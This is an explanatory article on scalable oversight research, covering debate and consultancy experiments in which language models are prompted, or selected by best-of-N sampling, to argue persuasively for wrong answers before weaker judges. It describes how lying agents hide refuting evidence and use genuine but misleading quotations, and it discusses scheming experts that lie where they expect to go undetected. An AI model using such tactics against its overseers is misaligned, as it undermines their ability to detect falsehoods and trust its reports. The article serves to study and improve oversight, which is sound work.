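# How oversight experiments model dishonest AI: assigned positions and self-chosen answers

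## Why oversight experiments need an agent that argues for wrong answers

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system that knows more or reasons better than its supervisor. Developers train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or score a model's outputs and training makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. RLHF depends on raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one. When they can't, training rewards answers that only sound right. Researchers have proposed several procedures that might still let a weaker supervisor get the truth from a stronger system, and they usually test these procedures with an agent that sometimes argues for a wrong answer.

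### A judge who cannot read the story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used hard comprehension questions from a dataset called QuALITY, about science fiction stories of about 28,000 characters each. A judge who had not read the story and could not open it had to choose between two answers, one right and one wrong. People who had the full text, many of them from New York University's debate team, wrote arguments for the judge and could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. General knowledge didn't help because the stories are invented. In 91% of the debates, the judge initially gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being right.

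The *judge* reads the arguments and decides. The *agent* is the better-informed or more capable party that argues for an answer. Michael and colleagues mostly used humans as agents, standing in for future AI systems. In later work the agent is nearly always a language model, and the judge is a human or a weaker model. A *protocol* is the set of rules for how they interact and reach a decision. In *debate*, two agents argue for opposite answers before the judge. In *consultancy*, one agent argues for one answer without an opponent and usually takes questions from the judge. Consultancy is closer than debate to ordinary chatbot use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy.

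In the story case, the agent has the text and the judge does not, a difference called *information asymmetry*. The judge may be just as intelligent as the agent. This is a convenient substitute for the gap that matters in the long run, which would also include reasoning and skill. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore added tasks in mathematics, logic and general knowledge where both sides see the same material and the judge is a weaker model. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, likewise had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific and technological developments before people without expertise in them.

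To score these experiments, researchers need *ground truth*, meaning answers known to be correct. QuALITY provides it because its annotators could consult the story while answering the questions. *Judge accuracy* is how often the judge picks the correct answer. *Win rate* is how often the judge picks the answer the agent defended, right or wrong. *Direct question answering* is the baseline in which a model or person answers without hearing any argument.

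In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) repeated the story experiment with GPT-4-Turbo as the agent. Without arguments, model judges were right 48% of the time and human judges 60%. Accuracy rose to 54% and 78% with consultancy, and to 76% and 88% with debate. A model judge with the full story scored about 92%, a rough ceiling. Much of the gain depends on the judge not seeing the story. On tasks where the judge had the same information as the agents, Kenton and colleagues found little or no benefit from debate over direct question answering.

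### Why honest agents prove nothing

If the agent always argued for the right answer, a judge who skipped the arguments and chose whatever the agent recommended would score 100%. A careful judge could not do better, and researchers could not tell the two judges apart by their scores.

A little algebra makes the problem plain. Let *q* be the share of questions on which the agent argues for the right answer, *a* the probability that the judge accepts a right answer when the agent defends it, and *b* the probability that the judge accepts a wrong one. Then, in consultancy:

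judge accuracy = *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *b*)

win rate = *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *b*

A judge who accepts everything has *a* = *b* = 1, so judge accuracy equals *q*, the agent's own rate of being right. With a perfectly honest and well-informed agent, *q* is 1 and both lines lose *b*, the number that matters for oversight. If the agent defends wrong answers half the time, as it is made to in most experiments, the same judge still has a win rate of 100%, but an accuracy of 50% reveals the failure.

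Current models are right often enough to make this a practical worry. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes a deliberately useless protocol, OpenTrust, in which the agent picks its answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of grade-school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. Measured by judge accuracy, OpenTrust would then beat most serious protocols with weak judges, even though it contains no oversight.

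Human judges may come to defer to the model even when the experiment isn't designed that way. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed data from a 2022 experiment in which people chatting with a language model had outperformed both the model alone and people alone. On factual questions, participants who went beyond one turn of conversation were less likely to answer correctly. Recchia and colleagues suggest that part of the original success came from participants answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model. This is a correlation, and harder questions may have prompted the longer conversations. Still, deference alone could account for much of what looked like skilled cross-examination.

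In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let newer models propose their own solutions to programming and logic problems. One-sided argument caused a related problem by making judges more inclined to agree with the agent, whether its solution was right or wrong. A judge could score well on plain accuracy by favouring whichever verdict was more common, so the researchers measured judges' accuracy separately on right and wrong solutions and averaged the two scores.

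So an experiment needs wrong answers and an agent that argues for them. Researchers also have to choose where the wrong answers come from, and this choice changes what kind of opponent the judge faces.

### Three properties of a dishonest agent

Oversight researchers call an agent "dishonest" when it defends a false claim before a judge, but the word combines three properties that can vary separately.

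One difference between a dishonest agent and a mistaken one is that the dishonest agent knows its answer is wrong. Researchers usually count a language model as knowing this if it gives the right answer when simply asked. An agent that knows which passage disproves its answer can steer the judge away from it. In the human consultancies of Michael and colleagues, 52% of the judges' errors arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. An agent that has merely misread the story has no reason to hide that passage and may well quote it.

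The falsehoods a judge sees also depend on who chose the answers, even if the quality of the arguments is the same. An experimenter who assigns answers at random spreads the false ones over easy and hard questions alike. An agent that chooses its own answers will be wrong mainly on questions it finds hard or, if it is scheming, on questions where it expects a lie to go undetected.

The last property is how hard the experimenter has optimised the agent to persuade. In the simplest case, the experimenter only prompts a model to defend a given answer. The experimenter can also sample many arguments and keep the most convincing one, or train the model with the judge's approval as its reward. A trained model may fool a judge who wasn't fooled by the prompted one.

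Three cases recur in the experiments and in the arguments about them. An *instructed liar* is an agent told to defend an answer the experimenter knows is wrong. A *sincere error* is a wrong answer an agent gives when simply asked the question. A *strategic lie* is a wrong answer an agent knowingly defends because doing so serves its reward or aim.

| | Does the agent know the answer is wrong? | Who chose the answer? | How hard has anyone optimised it to persuade? |
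|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed liar | Usually, though only the experimenter is sure to | The experimenter | As hard as the experimenter likes |
| Sincere error | No | The agent | Often not at all, but a trained persuader can also be mistaken |
| Strategic lie | Yes | The agent | Possibly very hard, if training rewarded it for convincing judges |

The categories in the table are not always distinct. Kenton and colleagues found that Gemini Pro 1.5, their strongest model, answered 12% of the reading questions wrong even with access to the article. When told to defend one of those wrong answers, the model counts as an instructed liar but does not know the answer is false. Some of the "lies" in any assigned-role experiment are of this kind, and their share grows as the questions get harder.

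Strategic lies are the most concerning case for AI safety. Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, starts from this case, with an expert that may be scheming, knows more than the judge, and chooses which side to argue. Most of the experiments instead involve instructed lies or sincere errors. Carro and colleagues prompted Claude Opus 4.5 to argue for assigned statements, with no further training, so their judges faced an instructed liar. Elasky and colleagues didn't force anyone to defend a position, and their judges faced mostly sincere errors. Applying either result to a strategic liar requires an argument that accounts for how the agents differ.

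### Catching a lie and rewarding the truth

An experiment of this kind may test how well the judge notices when the agent has argued for the wrong answer. In the notation above, this concerns *b* alone. It is the right test for a system already in use, whose answers somebody must accept or reject.

An experiment may instead test whether the protocol rewards an agent for telling the truth. If developers train the agent on the judge's verdicts, the protocol rewards honesty only if the agent gets more reward for defending the right answer than for defending the wrong one, so *a* has to exceed *b*. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues begin by drawing this distinction between a mechanism for catching a model's falsehoods and a training method that makes honesty the model's best policy.

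How often a judge rejects wrong answers doesn't determine whether an agent seeking its approval does better by being honest. A judge who accepts 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones misses most lies, yet the agent still does better by telling the truth. A second judge, who accepts only 10% of answers whether they are right or wrong, rejects most lies but gives the agent no incentive to be honest. Even if a judge accepts right answers more often on average, a capable agent could learn on which questions the judge prefers the wrong answer, and lie only on those.

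Judge accuracy mixes the two questions, and authors do not always say which one they mean to answer. Fabien Roger separated them in a comment on the Alignment Forum post of Kenton and colleagues' paper. He wrote that, for systems we are confident know the right answer, he mainly wanted to know whether a system trained to convince does best by arguing for the side it believes is true. He thought the paper's results were not meant to measure this, and that measuring it would probably require fine-tuning. Kenton and colleagues call their work "inference-only" because they prompted already trained models and treated the outcome as a proxy for training.

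More direct evidence has since begun to appear. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports training runs in which an AI judge provided the reward. The judge's accuracy eventually collapsed in training without an opponent but held up with debate. The paper leaves open whether the benefit extends to questions without a checkable answer, and whether such training would reduce deception or scheming.

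### The 2018 debate proposal

The incentive question came first. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human decides who gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's gain is the other's loss. In the paper's example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service only takes two weeks. The judge doesn't have to consider everything about both places, because each agent has a motive to raise the single point that defeats the other's case.

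"AI safety via debate" bases its argument on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this claim holds, the paper argues, agents that train by playing against copies of themselves should learn to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The paper treats whether the claim holds for a given kind of question and judge as an empirical question.

The agents in this game choose what to argue for and may even give the same answer, so neither has to lie. Irving and colleagues count it as an advantage that the method does not explicitly train agents for deception. Their experiment, however, assigned one player in advance to be honest and the other to lie. Both players saw an image of a handwritten digit that was hidden from the judge, an image classifier. They took turns revealing single pixels, six in all, and the classifier then decided between the two claimed digits. Given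 six random pixels, the classifier identified 59.4% of the digits. In the debate, the honest player won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to commit to one false digit at the start, and 74.4% when it did not.

Irving and colleagues fixed the roles because, if the honest player beats every possible liar, honesty is the best strategy and an agent trained to play optimally would end up honest. Human players gave them a second reason, because people may be inclined to tell the truth unless they are assigned the lie. An instructed liar can therefore help show whether agents have an incentive to be honest, but only if it lies about as well as any liar could. The pixel game came close to meeting this condition. A search program planned the liar's moves against the fixed classifier, tried all nine false digits for each image, and counted a win for the liar if any of them succeeded. Nobody can search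 the possible arguments about a story in the same way, so the strength of the inference in natural language depends on how good a liar the experimenter can produce.

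## Instructing a model to defend an assigned wrong answer

The simplest way to get a model to lie is to instruct it to. The experimenter takes a question with a known answer, picks a wrong answer, and tells the model which of the two to defend. This takes no training, so anyone with access to a capable model can try it. The most detailed account of the procedure is by Khan and colleagues, whose prompts Kenton and colleagues adapted. Several small decisions in the procedure affect how well the model lies.

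### Choosing the lie

Each QuALITY question has four possible answers. One group of annotators answered with no time limit, and another group had only 45 seconds with the text. Khan and colleagues kept the questions that every untimed annotator answered correctly and found unambiguous, but that fewer than half of the timed annotators got right. These questions have a clear answer that is hard to find in a quick read. The annotators had also marked the most tempting wrong answer, known as the best distractor. The agents argued over only the right answer and this distractor.

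A good distractor is easier to defend because a story of several thousand words usually contains a few sentences that seem to favour it. The model can quote those and leave out the rest. Khan and colleagues found it very hard to get a persuasive case for a wrong answer on other datasets, such as the exam questions of MMLU.

Kenton and colleagues reused these QuALITY questions, but on most of their other tasks they paired the right answer with a wrong option picked at random. For grade-school mathematics, they had a model write 32 programs for each problem and used one that computed an incorrect result as the wrong answer. For a set of logic puzzles, they created the wrong answer by negating the statements in the correct chain of reasoning. The wrong answer was especially hard to defend on graduate-level science questions, because the agents' source text was an expert's explanation of the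 correct answer, and whoever defended the wrong one had to find evidence for it there.

Some experiments give the liar a more plausible wrong answer to defend than others do, even when the same model plays the liar with nearly the same prompt. A judge may reject a randomly chosen wrong answer because it is implausible, so the rejection is weak evidence that the judge would also reject a convincing lie.

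### What the agent reads

Khan and colleagues prompt the model to act as an expert debater. The prompt contains the question, the answer to defend, the opponent's answer, the story and the debate so far. They tell the model that a judge who can't see the story will decide the debate, and that its goal is to persuade this judge. They also ask it to use a scholarly but assertive tone, present new evidence in each round, and attack any misleading quotations from the other side.

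The liar isn't told that its answer is wrong. It gets the same prompt as the truthful debater, apart from the answer it has to defend, so it has to work out from the story that it is lying. It usually can, because the filtering left only questions that careful readers answer correctly.

Before each argument, the agent writes private notes in a scratchpad that neither the judge nor the opponent sees. The instructions for these notes change each round. The agent first plans its case and selects quotations, then lists the biggest flaws in the opponent's argument, and finally prepares replies to the opponent's criticisms. When Khan and colleagues ran tournaments between versions of the prompt, the scratchpad made two 2023 models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo, more persuasive. An agent defending the wrong answer can also use the scratchpad to weigh the damaging passages before deciding what to leave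 out.

Consultants got a slightly different prompt, which reminded them not to concede and advised that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty." The prompt for ordinary debate lacked this advice, so the lying consultant had more explicit permission to deceive than the lying debater. This could explain a little of the difference between the two protocols, but probably not much. Khan and colleagues also included the advice in the prompt for debates in which the judge could ask questions, and human judges were exactly as accurate in those as in ordinary debate.

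### Checking the quotations

The judge hasn't read the story, so without some check on the evidence, a lying agent could invent a different plot and the judge couldn't tell. Khan and colleagues therefore had the agents mark their quotations, and a program searched the story for the same string of words, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. The program labelled each quotation as verified or unverified, and the researchers told the judge to trust only the verified ones.

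This makes it hard to forge evidence, but a liar can still mislead with a genuine sentence from the story that has nothing to do with the question or means something else in context.

The labels also help only if the judge pays attention to them. With the first versions of the judge's prompt, model judges believed unverified quotations as readily as verified ones. Khan and colleagues discovered this when they changed the labels in finished transcripts and accuracy stayed about the same. They then rewrote the prompt until judges voted less often for a debater whose quotations had lost their verified label.

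Khan and colleagues also tested how much quotations contributed. Judge accuracy fell in both debate and consultancy when agents could argue but not quote, and it rose well above its usual level when they could only quote. On these questions, the agents' own prose helped the liar more than the truthful side. The researchers kept it anyway because people find it more natural to read and it is closer to how people use language models.

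Each debate ran for three rounds, with both debaters writing at the same time. Debaters had at most 150 words per argument and a consultant had 300, so that a judge read up to 900 words in either protocol. Model judges tend to favour longer arguments, so without these limits a protocol could have looked better just because its transcripts were longer.

### Liars who give up

Models told to defend a wrong answer often concede. They may admit halfway through that the other answer fits the story better, even if the prompt forbids this. Khan and colleagues attribute this to honesty training.

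Concessions make a protocol look better than it is. If the liar conceded every time, the judge would be right every time without detecting a single lie. Khan and colleagues ran into this problem when they gave the wrong side a separate prompt with tips on how to deceive. Judge accuracy went up, but they found that the liar was often admitting that it had the wrong answer.

This is one of their reasons for giving both sides the same prompt. Another is that differences in wording could make the two agents behave differently and so reveal which one was lying. Also, in real use, nobody would know which agent should get the deceptive prompt. They also had to guard against wording that made the liar concede. After they reworded a small part of the consultant's prompt, the consultant conceded on an extra 3% of all questions. It helped to insert a message, written as if by the model, confirming which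 answer it would defend. The tempting distractors also helped, because a model is less inclined to abandon an answer that has some support in the text.

For the same reason, they chose between prompts by the agents' persuasiveness, measured as the win rate averaged over right and wrong assignments, rather than by judge accuracy. A prompt that makes the liar give up raises judge accuracy but lowers the average win rate. Tuning prompts for judge accuracy therefore risks selecting for bad liars without noticing. An accuracy figure from an assigned-role experiment is hard to interpret without knowing how often the liar conceded.

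### Why right and wrong answers come up equally often

In a debate over two opposite answers, one debater always defends the wrong one. In consultancy, the experimenter chooses how often the consultant defends the wrong answer, usually half the time. With model judges, Khan and colleagues ran two consultancies for every question, one for each answer, and averaged the results.

With *a* and *b* again as the judge's chances of accepting a right and a wrong answer, equal assignment gives:

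judge accuracy = ½ × *a* + ½ × (1 − *b*) = ½ + ½ × (*a* − *b*)

Accuracy depends only on the difference between *a* and *b*, so if a judge becomes more inclined to agree with everybody, both rise together and the effect cancels out. Model judges reached 54% accuracy in consultancy, which means they accepted right answers only 8 percentage points more often than wrong ones. For the human judges, at 78%, the difference was 56 points.

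For human judges, Khan and colleagues instead chose at random each time whether the consultant would be honest or lie. If each judge had met exactly as many honest consultants as lying ones, someone who had just agreed with several in a row might have started to expect a liar. To correct for any imbalance, the researchers calculated accuracy separately for honest and lying consultants and then averaged the two figures.

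Julian Michael, the first author of the 2023 experiment with human debaters, defended the equal split in a comment on *Open consultancy*. He wanted to measure how much useful information a judge gets from a protocol. If a consultant chose its own answers and was right 90% of the time, a judge could score 90% just by deferring to it, which isn't possible in a debate between two assigned answers. Differences in final accuracy would therefore partly reflect the accuracy a judge starts with in each protocol. Researchers could try to correct for this, but the results would be harder to interpret, and human judges might find it harder to stay calibrated.

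Assigning the consultant the right and wrong answers equally often also makes it easier to detect differences between protocols. When two answers are equally likely, the judge can gain one bit of information by learning which is correct. If the judge already knows that the consultant is right 90% of the time, the judge can gain only about 0.47 bits. A good protocol and a mediocre one will then produce more similar results, so an experiment needs more questions to tell them apart.

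Michael wrote that he meant such a consultant only as a baseline for comparing methods of supervision, and that he wouldn't want to answer real questions with the help of an adviser who defends the wrong answer half the time.

Consultancy is an easy baseline for debate to beat, however, because the judge hears a case for the right answer on only half of the questions, whereas a debate judge hears one on every question. Debate could do better for this reason alone, even if the debaters never exposed each other's lies. In *Open consultancy*, Roger likens ordinary consultancy to a one-round debate with one side removed at random. Khan and colleagues' word limits equalise the amount of text but not the chance of hearing the right answer defended. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the 50% chance of a wrong assignment probably makes consultancy a weak baseline in their own experiment.

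In his reply to Michael, Roger accepted random assignment as a "debugging baseline" for researchers who want to know how to make debate work. He thought someone who wants to know how best to use an expert they don't trust should compare debate with the best available alternative. This distinction seems fair, because random assignment makes two protocols comparable, but beating a consultant who lies half the time is a weak reason to adopt debate. A better test is whether the judge does better with a debate than with no help.

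### Results when only the agents can read the story

According to Kenton and colleagues, two experiments in 2022 found that debates between humans, with one or two turns of argument, did not make human judges significantly more accurate on QuALITY questions. Michael and colleagues then let skilled human debaters and a judge interact at greater length, and judges were 84% accurate with debate, compared with 74% with consultancy. When they replaced the human debaters with GPT-4, debate no longer helped.

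Khan and colleagues found a clear benefit with GPT-4-Turbo debaters soon afterwards. They improved the prompts as described above and used the most persuasive of 16 sampled arguments.

| Experiment | Agents | Judges | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Humans | Humans | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Humans | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | 54% | 76% |

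With debate, both kinds of judge also did far better than without any arguments. The human figures come from 21 judges, 47 questions and 953 judgements. They don't show that GPT-4-Turbo argued better than the New York University debaters, since the judges and questions were different. The debate result looks stable, because human accuracy in debate stayed between 86% and 92% in a series of pilot experiments with GPT-4 models and varying prompts. In one of these experiments, the agents used their first argument without any selection.

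Khan and colleagues read all 161 cases in which a human judge had chosen the wrong answer. In 74% of the consultancy mistakes, the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a lying consultant. The consultant quoted passages that seemed to support its answer and avoided those that would have refuted it. Judges often suspected this and asked for contrary evidence, but when the consultant offered none, they couldn't tell whether it was hiding evidence or had none to give.

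In debate, the opponent can supply the missing passage. But 67% of the mistakes in debate involved poor quotations from the debater with the right answer, who often overlooked a sentence that would have settled the question. Khan and colleagues conclude that the debaters' limited skill held accuracy back. So under the same instruction, the model was good at hiding evidence when assigned the wrong answer but not very good at finding it when assigned the right one. A more capable model might improve at both, and the effect on judge accuracy would depend on which improved more.

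### Results when the judge sees the same material

Kenton and colleagues ran the assigned-role comparison on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. The agent was always Gemini Pro 1.5, a 2024 model. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5. In three tasks, only the agents could read a source text. In five, the judge saw everything the agents saw, and the ninth included images that the judge and agents could all see.

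Debate outperformed consultancy on all nine tasks. This extended the earlier finding well beyond science fiction stories, though one would also expect debate to outperform a weak baseline.

Against direct question answering the picture was less favourable. Where the judge couldn't see the source text, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest. Even there, a judge who simply read the text did better than a judge who heard a debate about it. In the five tasks without hidden text, the result depended on the judge:

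- GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with debate than alone (p = 0.037).
- For Gemini Pro 1.0 there was no statistically significant difference (p = 0.1).
- Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse with debate than alone.

Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most relevant judges. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, so it was no weaker than the agents. On the image task, too, debate and direct question answering were statistically indistinguishable.

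Khan and colleagues had seen something similar in earlier work. They let GPT-4 judge debates between copies of itself on ten benchmarks, and it did worse than without debate on all of them except TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They point out that a judge with the same information as the debaters can ignore the transcript and rely on its own knowledge. A judge who hasn't read the story has to take the debaters' evidence into account.

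These results may understate how well debate can work. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the usual training prepares language models much better for answering questions directly than for judging debates. A little training in judging might change the comparison, but they didn't test this.

Their experiments also cast some doubt on how much the debaters' exchange contributes. Cutting debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect on accuracy, and in the story experiment of Khan and colleagues, model judges did best after one or two rounds. If judges mainly benefited from seeing lies refuted, the later rounds should have helped, because agents who write at the same time can't answer each other in the opening round. With prompted agents, much of the benefit seems to come from seeing an opening case for each answer, along with verified quotations when available. This strengthens the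 objection to using consultancy as a baseline. Agents trained to debate might make better use of the later rounds.

Another reason may be that judges can't always make use of a good refutation. Kenton and colleagues examined 24 debates in which Gemini Pro 1.5, their best judge, had picked the wrong answer. In 11 of the 12 about logic puzzles, the cause was an error in the judge's own reasoning, and the truthful debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the liar's argument. In six of the 12 from TruthfulQA, the question was ambiguous and the liar had interpreted it to suit its answer, which made the supposedly wrong answer partly defensible. The liar didn't need to be more eloquent to win in these cases.

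### Instructed liars in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use assigned positions with newer models and other subjects. Carro and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.5 which statements to defend, and found that debate helped human judges correct themselves, but not weaker AI judges. This is a reason not to substitute model judges for people, although both benefited in the older experiments from debate about stories hidden from the judges.

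*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used factual claims about COVID-19, on which people already hold strong beliefs, instead of invented stories. Two AI systems argued opposite sides, so one always had to defend the false side, regardless of what it would have answered if asked directly. The human judges held either mainstream or sceptical views. Debate outperformed a single AI adviser by 10% overall, with an improvement of 15.2% for mainstream judges and 4.7% for sceptics, who had often misjudged the claims at the start.

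Some of these judges leaned towards the truth before reading any arguments and others leaned away from it, whereas the readers of QuALITY debates started from even odds. Assigning true and false positions equally often controls for deference to the adviser but not for the judges' prior beliefs, so the separate figures for the two groups are more useful than the average. As in the earlier experiments, the size of debate's lead also depends on how often the lone adviser argued for the false side.

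The study also used AI judges instructed to imitate people of different beliefs. They reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for the human judges and 69.8% for AI judges without a persona. The persona judges' advantage over the human judges fits poorly with the results of Carro and colleagues, but the two experiments differ in their subject, their models and their judges' prior beliefs, any of which might explain the discrepancy.

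A small, informal experiment in 2026 tested whether judges benefit from being able to check a few facts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote descriptions of three fictional continents and 106 questions about them. For each question, it also wrote a right answer with a justification and a plausible wrong answer with a suggested line of argument, whereas human question writers wrote the wrong answers in QuALITY. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model, then debated each question with access to the description. The judge saw only the transcript but could ask a limited number of yes-or-no questions of another model that had read the description.

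When the judge was also Llama 3.3 70B and could ask no questions, the liar won only 1.9% of the debates. The truth may have been easy to defend on these questions, or Llama may be bad at lying, and testing only one unoptimised liar can't show which. The liar's win rate rose to about 9% when the judge could ask one or two questions, then fell to 5.3% with five and to zero in the 39 debates with twenty. A much smaller judge, Llama 3 8B, was wrong in 18.6% of debates when it could ask no questions and in 26.1% when it could ask two.

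The transcripts suggest two reasons why a little checking did harm. The fact-checking model sometimes rejected a claim by the truthful debater that was essentially correct but went slightly beyond the text, which accounted for about 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes. The smaller judge more often picked out a true but irrelevant statement by the liar, had the checker confirm it, and concluded that the liar's whole argument was sound. A better checker might fix the first problem. The second also affects the QuALITY set-up, where a liar can earn a judge's trust with a genuine quotation that doesn't bear on the question.

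## Selecting the most persuasive lie with best-of-N sampling

A model told to defend a wrong answer may argue for it badly. The experimenter can get more persuasive lies from the same model by having it write several arguments and submitting only the most convincing one. This is called best-of-N sampling, where N is the number of arguments written.

### How the selection works

In each round of a debate, Khan and colleagues had the agent write N arguments for its assigned answer, with the model's randomness increased so that the arguments differed. After a program had checked the quotations, GPT-4-Turbo scored each argument. Both debaters write at the same time, so the opponent's reply didn't exist yet. GPT-4-Turbo was given a stock reply in its place: "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong." It then had to name the better answer with a single letter. Each argument's score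 was the log probability that GPT-4-Turbo gave to the letter of the agent's answer, and the highest-scoring argument went into the transcript.

In one example, two arguments about a narrator's opinion of a man posing as an alien received probabilities of 99.98% and 95.4%. Both probabilities are high because the stock reply contains no evidence. The scores rank arguments by how well they do without real opposition, which isn't quite the same as how well they do in a debate.

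The scoring model couldn't see the story, so, like the judge, it favoured whatever sounded convincing to a reader who couldn't check it against the story. Scoring didn't require knowing which answer was right, so the procedure was the same for the truthful agent and the liar.

Best-of-N can replace training a model to persuade the judge, and it takes less effort. Both methods make winning arguments more common, but best-of-N does this by discarding arguments that would probably lose, without changing the model. It should also help when a liar sometimes concedes, since a concession will score badly and be discarded unless all N arguments are concessions. Khan and colleagues found that the scores of the 16 candidate arguments varied much more when the agent was defending the wrong answer. They took this to mean that the liar writes many poor arguments, which the selection removes.

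### How far selection can move a model

Let *u* be the probability that a given argument scores higher than a random sample from the model on the same prompt. A single sample is equally likely to have any *u* between 0 and 1. For the best of N samples, *u* has density N × *u*^(N−1), because any of the N samples can be the best and the other N − 1 must all score lower.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is zero when the two are identical, and its unit here is the nat. Averaging the logarithm of N × *u*^(N−1) over the selected arguments gives:

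divergence from the original model ≤ ln N − (N − 1)/N

The two sides are equal if no two arguments have the same score. Ties make the divergence smaller.

| N | Bound on the divergence, in nats | Share of the model's own arguments that the chosen one beats, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 32 | 2.50 | 97% |

These figures are for one argument. Over three rounds of best-of-16, the bound for everything a debater writes is about 5.5 nats. Doubling N doubles the compute needed for sampling but adds at most 0.69 nats per argument to the bound.

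The same density shows that selection makes no argument more than N times as likely as before. If a model would produce a highly deceptive argument once in a million attempts, best-of-16 produces it at most 16 times in a million. Training has no such limit and could make the argument common. A judge can therefore do well against best-of-16 without seeing the most effective lies.

### Letting a critic improve the argument

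Khan and colleagues also tried critique-and-refinement. A critic model that could read the story wrote several critiques of the agent's argument, a scoring model picked the most helpful one, and the agent used it to revise the argument. In principle this can improve on best-of-N, because the revision may use a quotation that none of the first drafts contained.

Revising arguments with critiques made debaters more persuasive than giving a single unrevised argument, but best-of-N made them more persuasive still. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, a GPT-4-Turbo debater using best-of-4 won 57% of its debates against the same model using 16 critiques. The debater using critiques won only 50.4% against the model with neither method. Combining the two methods was competitive, but no better than best-of-N for the same number of model calls. Khan and colleagues infer that writing a useful critique is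 harder than recognising a good argument.

Critiques caused particular trouble for the liar. The critic sometimes asked for evidence that didn't exist, and the liar then conceded. The researchers had to remind the liar of its assigned answer and allow it to ignore suggestions that would weaken its case. The liar was also more likely to mention the critique in its revised argument, which could have given it away. The researchers therefore rejected any argument containing the word "critique". Claude 2.1 occasionally refused to revise an argument on ethical grounds.

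### Rating truthful and lying debaters separately

To compare many debaters, Khan and colleagues used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the expected win rate of the first is:

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

They ran a tournament of 20 debaters, built from four models with varying amounts of selection and revision. Each pair debated 291 questions and then swapped sides, so a debater's rating reflects its persuasiveness for right and wrong answers alike. They set the rating of Claude 2.1 without selection to zero. Across three judge models, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 was rated 141, which corresponds to winning 69% of debates against that reference. GPT-3.5-Turbo was rated −60 even with best-of-16. The choice of model mattered more than the amount of selection.

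The overall rating can be calculated without knowing the right answers, which would make it useful for real oversight. But a debater can raise it by getting better at defending the truth, at lying, or at both. Khan and colleagues therefore also calculated separate ratings for each debater when it defended the right answer and when it defended the wrong one. When a model debates a copy of itself, the difference between these two ratings predicts the judge's accuracy. A difference of zero predicts 50% accuracy, and a 200-point advantage for the right answer predicts about 76%.

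### Persuasive debaters and persuasive consultants

Every model in the tournament had a higher rating when it defended the right answer, and the difference was larger for the more persuasive debaters. Khan and colleagues then had copies of each debater argue against each other on 400 new questions, and judges were more accurate when the debaters had a higher overall rating. The trend held with GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges, although GPT-4-Turbo had done all the scoring.

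Selecting for persuasiveness may have improved accuracy partly because genuine evidence from the story was the most persuasive material available. The selected arguments contained more verified quotations, and quotations helped the truthful side on these questions.

In consultancy, by contrast, consultants defending wrong answers gained more than those defending right answers as N grew, and judge accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues suggest that ordinary training had already made the models good at defending correct answers but poor at defending incorrect ones, so selection could help dishonest consultants more by picking out deceptive approaches that the models seldom used.

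Some of this decline follows from arithmetic. Let *a* and *b* again be the judge's chances of accepting a right and a wrong answer. If a consultant is assigned right and wrong answers equally often, its win rate is ½ × (*a* + *b*) and judge accuracy is ½ + ½ × (*a* − *b*). Since *a* can't exceed 1, a win rate of 80% limits accuracy to 70%, and a win rate of 100% makes it 50%. Khan and colleagues added the 100% case as an extra data point when they fitted their trend lines. Debate has no such limit, because when a model argues against a copy of itself, one of them always loses, so the average win rate stays at 50%.

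The danger is still real, because a judge with one extremely persuasive adviser would be in this position. But the falling line is weaker evidence than it looks that selection favours deception in particular, because it would also appear if the judge already accepted most right answers and selection made right and wrong answers alike more convincing.

The gap between the two protocols therefore depends on how strongly the experimenter selects for persuasiveness. The main comparison used best-of-16, and the gap would probably be narrower without selection.

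### Why best-of-4 made no difference to accuracy

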